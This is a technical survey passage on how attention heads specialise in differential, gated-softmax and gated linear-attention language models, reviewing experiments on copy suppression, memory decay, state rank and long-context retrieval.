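This argument is loose, because splitting a matrix into two factors can change how fast training changes it in different directions. The experiments give it some support. Peng and colleagues trained models with the architecture of Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 500 billion tokens. They found that their own linear mixture behaved almost exactly like a standard transformer when it had no normalisation. V1 with its normalisation averaged 46.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 45.9% for the standard transformer and 45.7% for a standard transformer with only the normalisation added. They did not train V1 without normalisation, but Ye and colleagues did, and it lost its advantage.

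A pair can therefore do more than two ordinary heads only if something nonlinear links its two attention maps. In V1 this is the normalisation applied to their difference, and in V2 it is the λ computed for each token.

### Negative heads in softmax models

Softmax models can also learn to subtract information, using whole heads whose OV circuits lower the logits of the tokens they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one such head, L10H7 in GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

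They found this mechanism in the head's weights. For 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits fall most. The QK circuit matches predictions with earlier tokens. For 96% of the vocabulary, when the query encoded a prediction of a token, that token's own key got the highest score. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, what remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions on web text.

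This is strong evidence of specialisation in a standard model, and Kong and colleagues' study has nothing comparable for a differential head. McDougall and colleagues also found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs in the Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism in those models.

Copy suppression and negative attention weights can have opposite effects on the same task. In the test with Mary and John, GPT-2's negative heads lower the logit of the correct name, because earlier heads have already predicted it. This may keep the model from becoming overconfident. In Kong and colleagues' examples, the differential model instead gives negative weight to the wrong name.

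L10H7 responds to a prediction that earlier layers have already made, but the two maps in a differential head are computed at the same time, so the second cannot respond to what the first copies. The second map could still respond to a prediction from an earlier layer, so a differential model might learn copy suppression either through a negative OV circuit, as GPT-2 does, or through the second map of a head that copies. Nobody seems to have checked which of these happens, if either does.

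Negative heads such as L10H7 weaken the case for building subtraction into the architecture, because softmax models evidently learn a useful form of it anyway. They don't contradict Ye and colleagues' assumption, though, since L10H7 doesn't need a partner with an exactly opposite output matrix.

Negative heads also complicate importance scores, because they can compensate for a disabled head and make it look less important than it is. When McDougall and colleagues disabled the three main heads that copy the correct name, L10H7 and another negative head had less to suppress, so they lowered the name's logit less. This accounted for 39% of the later heads' compensation.

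### Adding subtraction to trained heads

DEX, Kong and colleagues' method for trained softmax models, is designed to make use of redundant heads. In each layer, it modifies the half of the heads with either the lowest importance or the highest entropy. It gradually strengthens the subtraction to avoid disrupting what the model has already learned.

The choice of heads seemed to matter. In the three-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy on 11 benchmarks was:

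| Heads modified by DEX | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.2% |
| All | 61.9% |
| Lowest entropy | 62.8% |
| Lowest importance | 63.9% |
| Highest entropy | 64.2% |

This fits the idea that heads with diffuse attention have the most spare capacity. But WSC alone can produce differences this large, and on that pronoun test DEX may mainly have changed the model's default answer. WSC accounts for 2.4 points of the 4.0-point improvement in the bottom row. Over the other ten benchmarks, DEX averages 64.3%, while LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices, averages 64.4% after training on the same data.

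DEX also lowered CKA between heads, which Kong and colleagues interpret as greater diversity. That conclusion is doubtful because DEX's subtraction is linear and could be folded into W_O without changing what the model computes. Rotations don't change CKA, but other linear transformations can. If CKA is measured before W_O, as their description suggests, the same model could get two different scores depending on whether the subtraction is applied separately or folded into W_O.

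In the 400-million-parameter comparison, adding DEX to the standard transformer lowered CKA to about V1's level, even though DEX has no negative attention weights. Low CKA is therefore not unique to models that subtract one attention map from another.

### How much the second maps differ in their jobs

If every second map had its own job, a model should suffer when several heads have to share one. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Grouped Differential Attention*, tried this in models with 0.9 billion parameters. Each layer always had 48 softmax maps, but they varied how many were first maps and how many were second maps. The averages over their seven benchmarks were:

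| First maps sharing each second map | First maps per layer | Second maps per layer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 36.8 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 36.7 |
| 3 | 36 | 12 | 37.1 |
| 5 | 40 | 8 | 36.8 |
| 11 | 44 | 4 | 36.1 |

Scores barely changed until 11 heads shared each second map. Lim and colleagues see an advantage in moderate sharing, but the best result is only 0.3 points above the balanced model, and the results on either side of it show no gain. The more interesting finding is that the model loses little with a third as many second maps. This suggests that second maps in the same layer are largely interchangeable, as they would be if they mostly cancelled a common pattern such as attention to BOS. It fits less well with the idea that each one picks out a particular wrong answer for its own head.

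This evidence is indirect, because each reduction in second maps came with an increase in first maps, which could have made up for a real loss. Lim and colleagues also did not examine the attention maps. In another experiment, they enlarged a trained model from 400 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The version with four first maps per second map scored 40.9, compared with 39.9 for the balanced version, but it also had 40 softmax maps per layer instead of 32, and about half of its gain came from a single mathematics test.

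In *NDT*, Ghoshal, Buckchash and colleagues (2026) claim that the second map carries information that complements the first, rather than noise. For example, one map might capture emotional words and the other the context that modifies them. They therefore argue that a model should add the maps. Their Non-Differential Transformer combines two to four maps using learned weights. They tested it on classifying the sentiment of reviews and financial tweets, using two-layer models with under 9 million parameters.

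On each of the four datasets, the best version beat differential attention by between 0.3 and 1.4 percentage points. However, this compares the best of 12 versions with a single differential model. A fairer comparison uses two maps in both models and restricts the new one to positive weights:

| Dataset | Adding two maps | Subtracting the second map |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.6% | 84.2% |
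| SST-2 film reviews | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Financial tweets | 80.9% | 82.3% |

Addition does better on two datasets and worse on two. The test set of financial tweets has only 1,194 examples, so a difference of one or two points there could easily be due to chance. Sentiment classification also doesn't require a model to copy a name or retrieve a fact from a long text, tasks in which giving weight to the wrong token would do more harm.

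Ghoshal and colleagues infer specialisation largely from the learned weights, which measure how strongly a map counts, not what it attends to. The signs of the weights are also hard to interpret, because versions restricted to weights between −1 and 1 mostly learned negative ones, which amounts to subtraction, while unrestricted versions learned positive ones. With two maps, the restricted version's first-layer weight was between −0.20 and −0.21 on three of the four datasets, so it may have stayed close to its starting value.

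Kong and colleagues' direct comparison of the two maps is more informative because it comes from a language model. It suggests that any complementary information is concentrated in the few tokens that receive the most attention. One could test whether such information exists by removing the second map's weight on just those tokens and seeing which predictions change.

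## Gated linear attention: heads with a fading memory

Output gates, forget gates and subtraction all keep softmax, so the model has to store the key and value of every earlier token. Gated linear attention removes softmax, so a head can compress all earlier tokens into a matrix of fixed size. Generating the next token then takes the same compute and memory however long the text gets. *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) developed a version called GLA. Some released models use a related design, either Mamba-2 or gated DeltaNet, in most of their attention layers.

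### Attention as a running sum

A softmax head exponentiates the product of each query with each key, so it needs all the old keys whenever a new query arrives. Suppose the weight is just the product qᵢ · kⱼ, without the exponential. We can then rearrange the head's output:

rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ) vⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ) qᵢ

The sum in brackets does not involve the query. Each term vⱼ kⱼᵀ is a matrix that stores one value under one key, and the head can add these matrices up as it reads. Its memory, or state, is the running sum:

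Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ kᵢᵀ

The head reads from it by multiplying by the query, rᵢ = Sᵢ qᵢ.

The original linear attention of 2020 transformed queries and keys so that their products were positive, then divided by the sum of those products, much as softmax does. Later models mostly dropped both steps. Lin, He and colleagues point out that neither GLA nor Mamba-2 divides by a sum.

A plain running sum never forgets, so old pairs stay at full strength. A forget gate fixes this by shrinking the whole state before each new pair goes in:

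Sᵢ = fᵢ Sᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ kᵢᵀ

After three tokens the state is f₃f₂ v₁k₁ᵀ + f₃ v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ. Each pair has shrunk by every gate that came after it, so position i reads position j with the weight

wᵢⱼ = Fᵢⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ)

Here Fᵢⱼ is the same product of gates as in FoX. The table of these weights is the implicit attention map. The model doesn't need to compute it to generate text, but its output is the same as if it had. In the five-token example, with query-key products equal to the earlier logits and every gate at 0.5, the two designs compare as follows:

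| | BOS | A | B | C | A (query) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key product | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Product of gates, F | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Weight in linear attention | 0.125 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Weight in FoX | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 1 |

Tokens with a product of zero get a weight of exactly zero, which softmax cannot produce. With ten more unrelated tokens between C and the query, forgetting reduces B's weight to 0.0007 in linear attention, and no other token gains the lost weight. In FoX, the nearest tokens gain it.

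### Gates for whole heads and gates for channels

Mamba-2 has one gate value per head at each token, so everything in the head's state fades at the same rate. The derivation in *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) shows that a single quantity Δ, computed from the current token, controls both forgetting and writing. In the notation used here, with a as the head's learned base rate of forgetting,

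Sᵢ = exp(−a Δᵢ) Sᵢ₋₁ + Δᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

If a is 1, a token with a Δ of 0.01 barely enters the memory and leaves 99% of it intact, while a token with a Δ of 3 enters strongly and erases 95% of what was there. If a is much smaller, the head can take in important tokens without losing older ones.

GLA gives every entry of the key, or channel, its own gate. The weight becomes a sum over channels c, each with its own fading:

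wᵢⱼ = Σ꜀ qᵢ꜀ kⱼ꜀ (αⱼ₊₁,꜀ × … × αᵢ꜀)

One GLA head can therefore hold short and long memories at once. Suppose the query has entries 1 and −0.5, the key has entries 1 and 1, and the channels have gates of 0.5 and 1. The token's weight is 0.5 when it is new, 0 one position later and −0.25 after two. The token therefore goes from adding to the output to subtracting from it, which couldn't happen with a scalar gate because that can only shrink a weight towards zero.

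Yang and colleagues compared gates in 340-million-parameter models trained on 7 billion tokens:

| Gate | Training perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 23.21 |
| One fixed value per head | 16.55 |
| One value per head, computed from the text | 15.56 |
| One value per channel, computed from the text | 14.77 |

Some forgetting, even at a fixed rate, gives most of the gain. The GLA models in this table have four heads per layer. With eight heads, perplexity rose to 15.29, and with a single head it fell to 14.61. GLA's total memory in a layer is inversely proportional to the number of heads, so the single head has four times as much memory as the four heads together, and the comparison can't isolate whether heads need to divide the work. Still, the single-head layer did slightly better, perhaps because its channels can divide the work instead.

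In gated DeltaNet, an old token's weight also depends on the keys that come after it. Before storing a new pair, the head uses the delta rule to remove part of what its state already holds under the new key: Sᵢ = αᵢ Sᵢ₋₁ (I − βᵢ kᵢ kᵢᵀ) + βᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ, where αᵢ is a scalar forget gate, βᵢ sets how much to replace and I is the identity matrix. If the same key recurs with β at 1, the old value disappears from memory however recent it is, while a later key at right angles to the old one leaves it untouched. For a later key k′ in between, with β at 1 and no fading, the old token's weight changes from q · kⱼ to q · kⱼ − (kⱼ · k′)(k′ · q), which can be negative. The keys need a length of 1 here, and *ATMA* (2026) reports that the memory diverged with longer ones. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026) notes that the delta rule cannot erase the memory quickly on its own, because it clears only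 one direction of the state per token, but the gate α makes fast erasure possible.

### What a head gains and loses without softmax

The weights in a linear head don't have to sum to a fixed total. If the query is at right angles to every key in memory, the weights are all zero and so is the output. An attention sink so has no obvious purpose there, although Yang and colleagues do not report how much weight the first token gets in GLA.

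However, the full GLA layer normalises each head's output before W_O, as the first version of differential attention does, which scales a small output back up to a standard size. The output gate, which comes after the normalisation, probably keeps a GLA head's output small in practice. This gate uses Swish (also called SiLU), so it can go slightly below 0 or well above 1, unlike the sigmoid gates of Qiu and colleagues.

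Weights can also be negative, because the product of a query and a key can have either sign. In the sentence about Mary and John, a linear head could subtract John's value using one attention map, whereas differential attention needs two. We would have to measure trained heads to know whether they do this.

The main loss is sharpening. Take one matching token with a query-key product of 3 and 1,000 distractors with a product of 0.1 each, and ignore fading:

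| | Match | Each distractor | Match's share with softmax | Match's share with linear attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original products | 3 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| All products multiplied by 10/3 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

At first, both heads give the match only a small share of the total weight because there are so many distractors. A softmax head can fix this with longer query or key vectors, because exponentials turn differences between scores into ratios between weights. This raises the ratio of the match's weight to one distractor's from 18 to about 16,000. In the linear head the ratio stays at 30, because multiplying every score by the same number changes the size of the output but not the mixture. GLA's normalisation then removes the change in size as well.

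A share of 0.03 somewhat overstates the problem, because values that point in different directions partly cancel. If the values are uncorrelated and have size 1, the match contributes a vector of size 3 and the distractors together contribute one of about 3.2, which is still a poor signal. In the sharpened softmax head, the corresponding sizes are 0.94 and 0.002.

The linear head can improve only by changing the directions of its queries and keys so that distractors score closer to zero. For the match to reach a share of 0.94, each distractor's query-key product would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.0002. Fading helps when the match is recent. With every gate at 0.99, the match's share rises to 0.23 if it is the current token and the 1,000 distractors come just before it. But if the match is 1,000 tokens back and the distractors are more recent, its weight falls from 3 to 0.0001.

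### How much a fixed-size memory can hold

Suppose a linear head without gates has stored several pairs under keys of length 1 and now looks up one of them, using the stored key k as the query. It retrieves

v + Σⱼ (kⱼ · k) vⱼ

where v is the value it wants and the sum runs over all the other pairs. Retrieval is exact only if the other keys are at right angles to k or their contributions happen to cancel. A space with 128 dimensions has room for only 128 directions that are all at right angles to each other, so a head with 128-entry keys can hold at most 128 arbitrary pairs without any interference.

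Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, express this limit through the rank of the state, which is the number of independent directions it contains. Each token adds a matrix of rank 1, so after t tokens the rank is at most t, and it can never exceed d, the number of dimensions. They prove this for plain linear attention and also for the delta rule, even though the delta rule saves space when a key repeats by replacing the old value instead of adding to it.

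Interference begins well before the memory is full unless training makes the keys nearly orthogonal. Two random unit-length keys with d entries have a dot product of about 1/√d in magnitude, so n other stored pairs with uncorrelated values add noise of about √(n/d), compared with a signal of 1. With 128 dimensions, the noise is about 0.5 for 32 other pairs, 1 for 128 and 2.8 for 1,000.

Forget gates keep this noise from growing without limit. If every gate is 0.99, the noise settles at about 0.63, as if the head held only about 50 full-strength pairs. But the pair being retrieved also fades, and it drops below the noise after roughly 46 tokens. A head can do better by storing unimportant tokens only weakly, as Mamba-2 does with a small Δ.

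A softmax head avoids the problem by using more memory. With keys and values of 128 entries each, it stores 256 numbers per token, or about 2.1 million after 8,192 tokens. The linear head's state always holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the softmax head stores for its first 64 tokens. Movahedi and colleagues describe this fixed size as the main bottleneck of such models. The fixed size limits what a head can copy from a long context, even if its keys and queries match well.

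### Decay rates as a form of specialisation

No known study scores individual heads in GLA for previous-token attention, induction or retrieval, and the closest work on Mamba-2 examines whole blocks of layers. Researchers have more often measured how long heads retain information.

In *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026), each head of a matrix memory has a gate computed from the text. A head's memory length is the number of tokens after which the product of its gates falls to 1/e, or about 37%. The heads split into a group that forgets quickly and a group that forgets slowly, although the design didn't require this. The slowest kept information about ten times as long as the model's separate recurrent state, whose useful content lasted for tens of tokens. This resembles the split between local and global heads in FoX, so forget gates may tend to produce such a split with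 or without softmax.

The division does not appear in every model. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026), a small model whose units communicate in on-off spikes, learns one fixed decay factor per head. All heads in its first four blocks had similar memory lengths, with half-lives between 7.1 and 10.7 tokens across four training runs. The fixed decay factors might be the reason, since they prevent a head from keeping its memory through one passage and clearing it at the next, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell.

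Memory in Gated DeltaNet heads needs more careful measurement, because the gate is only one of two causes of forgetting. *SpectralShift* (2026) splits the decay rate into a part from the gates, which is the same for the whole head, and a part from the delta rule, which differs between directions in the state. A head with all its gates near 1 can still lose a token quickly if later tokens have similar keys, so the gates set only an upper limit on how long the head remembers.

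In the first version of Mamba, memory length is almost the only thing that can vary. Mamba has no heads in the usual sense and processes each channel of its input separately. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) unrolls this process into implicit attention maps, one per channel, each the sum of several smaller maps. Counting the smaller maps, Mamba has about a thousand times as many as a transformer. But all the channels in a layer share the vectors that act as queries and keys, so their maps differ only in how strongly each token is written and how fast it fades, whereas every softmax head can learn its own QK circuit. The number of maps therefore greatly exaggerates how many different jobs a Mamba layer can do.

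Ali and colleagues also compared maps from a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and a Pythia model with 160 million. In both, connections between distant tokens appeared mainly in the deeper layers, which fits with every head in the first two layers of a FoX model being local. These are example maps that cover only the first 64 tokens, so "distant" means a few dozen tokens at most. The Mamba maps show rescaled absolute values, so they hide which weights were negative and how the totals differed.

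These maps cover only the recurrent part of the layer and leave out Mamba's output gate and its short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) includes both and extends the method to other gated models. Its maps are closer to effective weights, because a token that looks important in the recurrent part may contribute nothing once the gate closes.

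### Two groups of heads in Qwen3-Next

The most detailed study of individual heads in a released model is on Qwen3-Next. Every fourth layer uses softmax attention with an output gate, and the rest use gated DeltaNet. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tracked the rank of each linear head's state as the model processed text, counting every direction at least 0.01% as strong as the strongest one.

The heads fell into two groups of about equal size. In one, the rank climbed towards the maximum of 128, while in the other it stayed low. Both groups were spread across the model's layers in no clear order. A head's rank relative to the others in its layer stayed much the same as the text went on, and the same heads had low ranks on ordinary prose, code and mathematics. Only text that repeated in a loop disrupted this pattern.

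They then removed each group in turn from the two versions of the model:

| Model and heads removed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Needle in a haystack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, none | 75.0% | 100.0% | 93.8% |
| Instruct, high-rank | 68.8% | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| Instruct, low-rank | 25.0% | 75.0% | 46.9% |
| Thinking, none | 78.1% | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| Thinking, high-rank | 65.6% | 90.6% | 62.5% |
| Thinking, low-rank | 25.0% | 75.0% | 43.8% |

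Removing low-rank heads damaged the Instruct model far more than removing high-rank heads, even though high-rank heads hold more information. Sun, Zhang and colleagues conclude that high-rank heads are largely redundant. That conclusion is too strong for the Thinking model, whose needle score fell by 28 points when its high-rank heads were removed. All the scores are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each test had only 32 questions. If so, a fall from 93.8% to 90.6% is a difference of one question, but a fall to 46.9% is too large to be due to chance.

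The function of the low-rank heads is much less certain. Sun, Zhang and colleagues suggest that these heads select specific information, as induction heads do, but did not score them for prefix matching or copying. Low rank might simply reflect a short memory. If a head's gates are all 0.5, any token more than 13 positions back falls below the paper's 0.01% threshold, so the rank stays at about 14 or less. If the gates are all 0.99, more than 900 tokens stay above the threshold, enough to fill all 128 dimensions. The paper's proofs that ranks remain stable omit the forget gate. Comparing gate values between the two groups of heads would be the obvious way to check whether memory length explains the difference, but the paper doesn't report them.

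How full a head looks also depends on the threshold. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) found that heads in a DeltaNet model with 370 million parameters used 5% of their available rank on average, ranging from 1% to 16%. This supports the view that heads use their memory unevenly. But none of these heads came near the limit that half of Qwen3-Next's linear heads seem to approach, and a stricter measure of rank could explain some of the gap.

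*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, interprets attention maps from Qwen3-Next as a sign that linear heads are less specialised than softmax heads. The maps of linear heads in the same layer overlapped more than those of softmax heads, reached less far back and showed no clear structure. But two linear heads with short memories will have overlapping maps whatever they write, just as two softmax heads with the same sink do. Heads that read from much the same places could therefore still extract different information, and the damage from removing only low-rank heads shows that linear heads are not interchangeable.

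### Linear layers that prepare a softmax head's query

Heads with short memories could also help find a needle without retrieving it themselves. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found this in Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0, which combine softmax layers with linear layers (gated DeltaNet in Qwen3.5, Mamba-2 in Granite 4.0). Their prompts list eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and then ask for the value of one key. A softmax layer looks up the answer, but the linear layers just before it determine which key it looks for.

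To show this in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, they ran two prompts with the same list but different questions. They copied the output of three consecutive linear layers at the last token of one prompt into the other, and in 99% of cases the model then answered the question from the first prompt. Copying only the recurrent states of those three layers just before the last token worked equally well, so the memory of these layers holds the identity of the requested key. Storing that identity takes little capacity, and it only has to last from the question to the answer.

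The role does not seem to depend on the exact form of forgetting. Zeng and colleagues removed the corresponding block of Mamba-2 layers from a one-billion-parameter Granite model, and accuracy fell to 1%. When they replaced the block with a gated DeltaNet block from a small Qwen3.5 model, using linear maps to translate between the two models' hidden states, accuracy recovered to 92%.

They did not test individual heads, but their results suggest that no single head would be enough to change the answer in Qwen3.5. In the 9-billion-parameter model, inserting the output of any one of the three layers never changed the answer, while inserting all three almost always did. In the Granite model, one layer alone redirected 93% of answers, so a search for individual heads with this role would be more likely to succeed there.

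## Copying and retrieval performance under each change

Copying and retrieval tests score only a model's answers, so researchers can run them on any architecture without examining its heads. A standard transformer relies largely on induction and retrieval heads to pass these tests. A high score from another architecture shows that the model can copy or retrieve, but not which part of it does so. The studies used different models, context lengths and tasks, so each score is comparable only with the baseline from the same study.

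### Output gates and stretched contexts

Qiu and colleagues compared a gated and an ungated model on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks such as needle tests and variable tracking. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and had been trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. They raised the base of RoPE from 10,000 to 1 million, which slows its rotations, and trained both models on another 80 billion tokens in contexts of 32,000 tokens. Then, without further training, they extended the context to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, which rescales the rotations.

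| Context length | Ungated, before YaRN | Gated, before YaRN | Ungated, after YaRN | Gated, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 8,000 | 85.88 | 87.11 | 71.52 | 80.01 |
| 16,000 | 83.15 | 84.61 | 61.23 | 76.74 |
| 32,000 | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Before YaRN, the two models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, the longest context they had trained on. Removing attention sinks therefore did little for retrieval at the trained length. After YaRN extended the context, the gated model scored 27 points higher than the other at 128,000 tokens.

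That gap is widest at 32,000 tokens, where the models had scored about the same before YaRN, so length alone doesn't explain it. At that length, YaRN lowered the ungated model's score by 41.6 points and the gated model's by only 6.9. Going from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens then lowered the gated model's score by 14 points and the ungated model's by 6, though the ungated model started from a lower score. The gate therefore seems to protect a model more from the change in position encoding than from the extra text.

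Qiu and colleagues suggest that ungated models rely on sinks to regulate their attention, and that sinks adapt badly when YaRN changes the rotations. In the five-token example with no match and a BOS value of size 0.1, the head writes a vector of size 0.19 when the BOS logit is 2. If rescaled rotations lowered that logit to 0, the size would rise to 0.40. YaRN doesn't directly affect an output gate, because the model computes the gate from the hidden state without rotation.

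This is a hypothesis, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation of how sinks affect longer contexts. One test would be to extend the context of a model whose gates stay above 0.5, since it keeps both the non-linearity and the sinks. If that model did as badly as the ungated one, the sinks would be the likely cause. The RULER averages also combine several skills, so we can't tell from them how much of the collapse was a failure to copy.

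### Forget gates: long-range retrieval with mostly local heads

Forget gates seem more likely than output gates to harm retrieval, because they can only weaken attention to distant text. Lin, He and colleagues tested this with 760-million-parameter models trained on about 48 billion tokens with a context length of 16,384. The models had to retrieve a "needle", a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco. The prompt ended with the first nine words of that sentence, so the model only had to find where those words appeared earlier and copy what followed, as an induction head does. In an easier version, the needle also contained the question. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10.

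With or without the Pro additions, FoX retrieved the needle almost perfectly in both versions of the test at every length up to 16,384 tokens. The standard transformers were perfect on the easier version but sometimes failed the harder one. Lin, He and colleagues attribute these failures to the models' small size and lack of instruction training. Mamba-2, DeltaNet and HGRN2, another recurrent model with forget gates, did poorly even within the training length.

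This result is compatible with most FoX heads being local, because retrieval needs few heads at a time, about 1% of them in Llama 3.1 8B. The FoX model has 24 layers with 24 heads each, so even if only a tenth of its heads were global, it would have about 58 global heads.

The gates in those heads have to stay very close to 1. Even with a constant gate of 0.9997, a needle 16,000 tokens back keeps only 0.8% of its unnormalised weight. If every other token has a logit of 0, the needle needs a logit of about 12.9 to get half of the attention, compared with 9.7 in a head without forget gates.

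FoX also uses distant text outside needle-in-a-haystack tests. Lin, He and colleagues measured the loss at each position in long documents from the LongCrawl64 dataset. These documents start at random points, so tokens at every position are about equally hard to predict given the same amount of preceding text. If loss is still falling at position 15,000, the model must be getting something useful from text that far back. Loss fell throughout the training length for FoX and the transformers, but for the recurrent models it began to flatten at around 5,000 tokens and stopped improving after 10,000.

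They also tested the models on 14 tasks from LongBench, including question answering, summarisation and code completion. The LongBench column below averages the 14 scores, which is only a rough guide because the tasks use different metrics.

| Model | Short-context tasks | LongBench |
|---|---|---|
| FoX, Pro | 50.9 | 21.4 |
| Transformer with the Pro additions | 50.4 | 21.2 |
| FoX without the Pro additions | 49.8 | 18.3 |
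| Standard transformer | 49.1 | 17.2 |
| Mamba-2 | 50.2 | 13.7 |
| HGRN2 | 49.5 | 11.7 |
| DeltaNet | 48.0 | 12.6 |

Mamba-2 almost matched the best models on short texts but fell far behind on long ones. Code completion was the exception. HGRN2 had the highest score on both of those tasks, perhaps because the nearest lines of code are often enough to predict the next one.

A forget gate doesn't guarantee that retrieval will work beyond the training length, where results were unstable. Both versions of FoX could retrieve some needles at those lengths, but so could the transformer with the Pro additions, which has no forget gate. FoX Pro's retrieval depended on the learning rate and the amount of training, and more training often made it worse. Lin, He and colleagues suspect that the models gradually overfit to the training length.

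### Differential attention: one needle among several

Subtracting a second attention map should help most when several passages compete for attention. *Differential Transformer* tests this with needles that each assign a "magic number" to a city. The model has to give the numbers for one or two of the cities, so the other needles are distractors in exactly the same form. Ye and colleagues compared V1 and standard models with about 3 billion parameters in contexts of 4,000 tokens, the length used in training:

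| Needles in the text | Cities asked about | Standard transformer | V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

Both models scored perfectly with a single needle. V1's advantage grew as Ye and colleagues added distractors, as the noise-cancelling account predicts. They ran 50 trials for each answer position, so a 30-point gap is much too large to be due to chance.

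They then trained both models on another 1.5 billion tokens to extend their contexts to 64,000, and asked about one city out of eight. The averages cover five positions of the answer, from the start of the text to the end. The last two columns give the scores when the answer was a quarter of the way in:

| Context length | Standard, average | V1, average | Standard, a quarter in | V1, a quarter in |
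|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 16,000 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 24,000 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 32,000 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 40,000 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 48,000 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 56,000 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 64,000 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

V1's average accuracy was higher than the standard model's at every context length. The standard model's average fell to 0.50 at 40,000 tokens, rose to 0.78 at 56,000 and then fell again, although Ye and colleagues describe its decline as gradual. V1 also scored poorly in some tests. When the answer was at the very start of a 32,000-token text, it scored 0.44 and the standard model scored 0.88.

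These swings are also too large to be chance, so both models probably had trouble at particular positions. The cause might be too little training during context extension, since Qiu and colleagues used more than 50 times as many tokens to reach a context of only 32,000. Part of V1's lead in long contexts could then come from coping better with the change to RoPE, as the gated models did with YaRN. That wouldn't explain its lead at 4,000 tokens, where the context had not been extended.

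The attention scores are consistent with the accuracies. V1 attended more to the answer than the standard model did even when the answer was at the start of the context, where it scored 0.27 in V1 and 0.03 in the standard model. Irrelevant text never scored above 0.02 in V1. But a model can still retrieve an answer with a low attention score. The standard model's score for answers at the end of the context was only 0.09, yet it retrieved them every time at all eight lengths.

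On ordinary text, V1's advantage is smaller and less specific to copying. Ye and colleagues used a method from *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) to split the loss of their 1.4-billion-parameter models between tokens that complete a phrase already seen in the context and all other tokens. V1 lowered the loss from 0.898 to 0.880 (2.0%) on the repeated phrases and from 3.272 to 3.247 (0.8%) on everything else. The improvement on repeated phrases was therefore proportionally larger but smaller in absolute terms.

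V1 also did better at learning from examples in the prompt. Ye and colleagues gave the extended models up to 64,000 tokens of labelled examples for four classification tasks with 6 to 150 classes. V1's average accuracy was 5.2 to 21.6 percentage points higher, depending on the task. On TREC, a question-classification task, its accuracy also varied much less when they reordered the examples, either randomly or by alternating between classes. These results are weaker evidence about copying, because Yin and Steinhardt found that learning a task from examples depends mainly on function-vector heads.

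Ye and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers and summaries stayed true to a text that contained the correct facts. GPT-4o judged V1 accurate more often on all six datasets, by 7 to 19 points. Each dataset had only 100 samples, so the smaller differences could be chance, but improvement on all six is some evidence that the effect is real.

All of these scores come from the developers' own models. The independent V1 models from Kong and colleagues and from Kobyzev and colleagues beat their baselines by only about half a point on average across general benchmarks. This neither replicates nor contradicts the needle results, because subtraction could help mainly on texts with many distractors.

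### Linear attention: early tests of copying and recall

Models with a fixed-size memory face a limit on copying that softmax models don't. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Repeat After Me*, and the core of the argument is a count. To copy any string of n tokens from a vocabulary of V, a model needs a different memory state for each of the Vⁿ possible strings. A memory of b bits has only 2ᵇ states, so

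n ≤ b / log₂ V

A softmax transformer does not have this limit because its stored keys and values grow with the text. Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in the model's size. In their experiments, transformers learned to copy from fewer examples and generalised better to longer strings. Pretrained transformers greatly outperformed Mamba models at copying text and looking up entries in a phone book.

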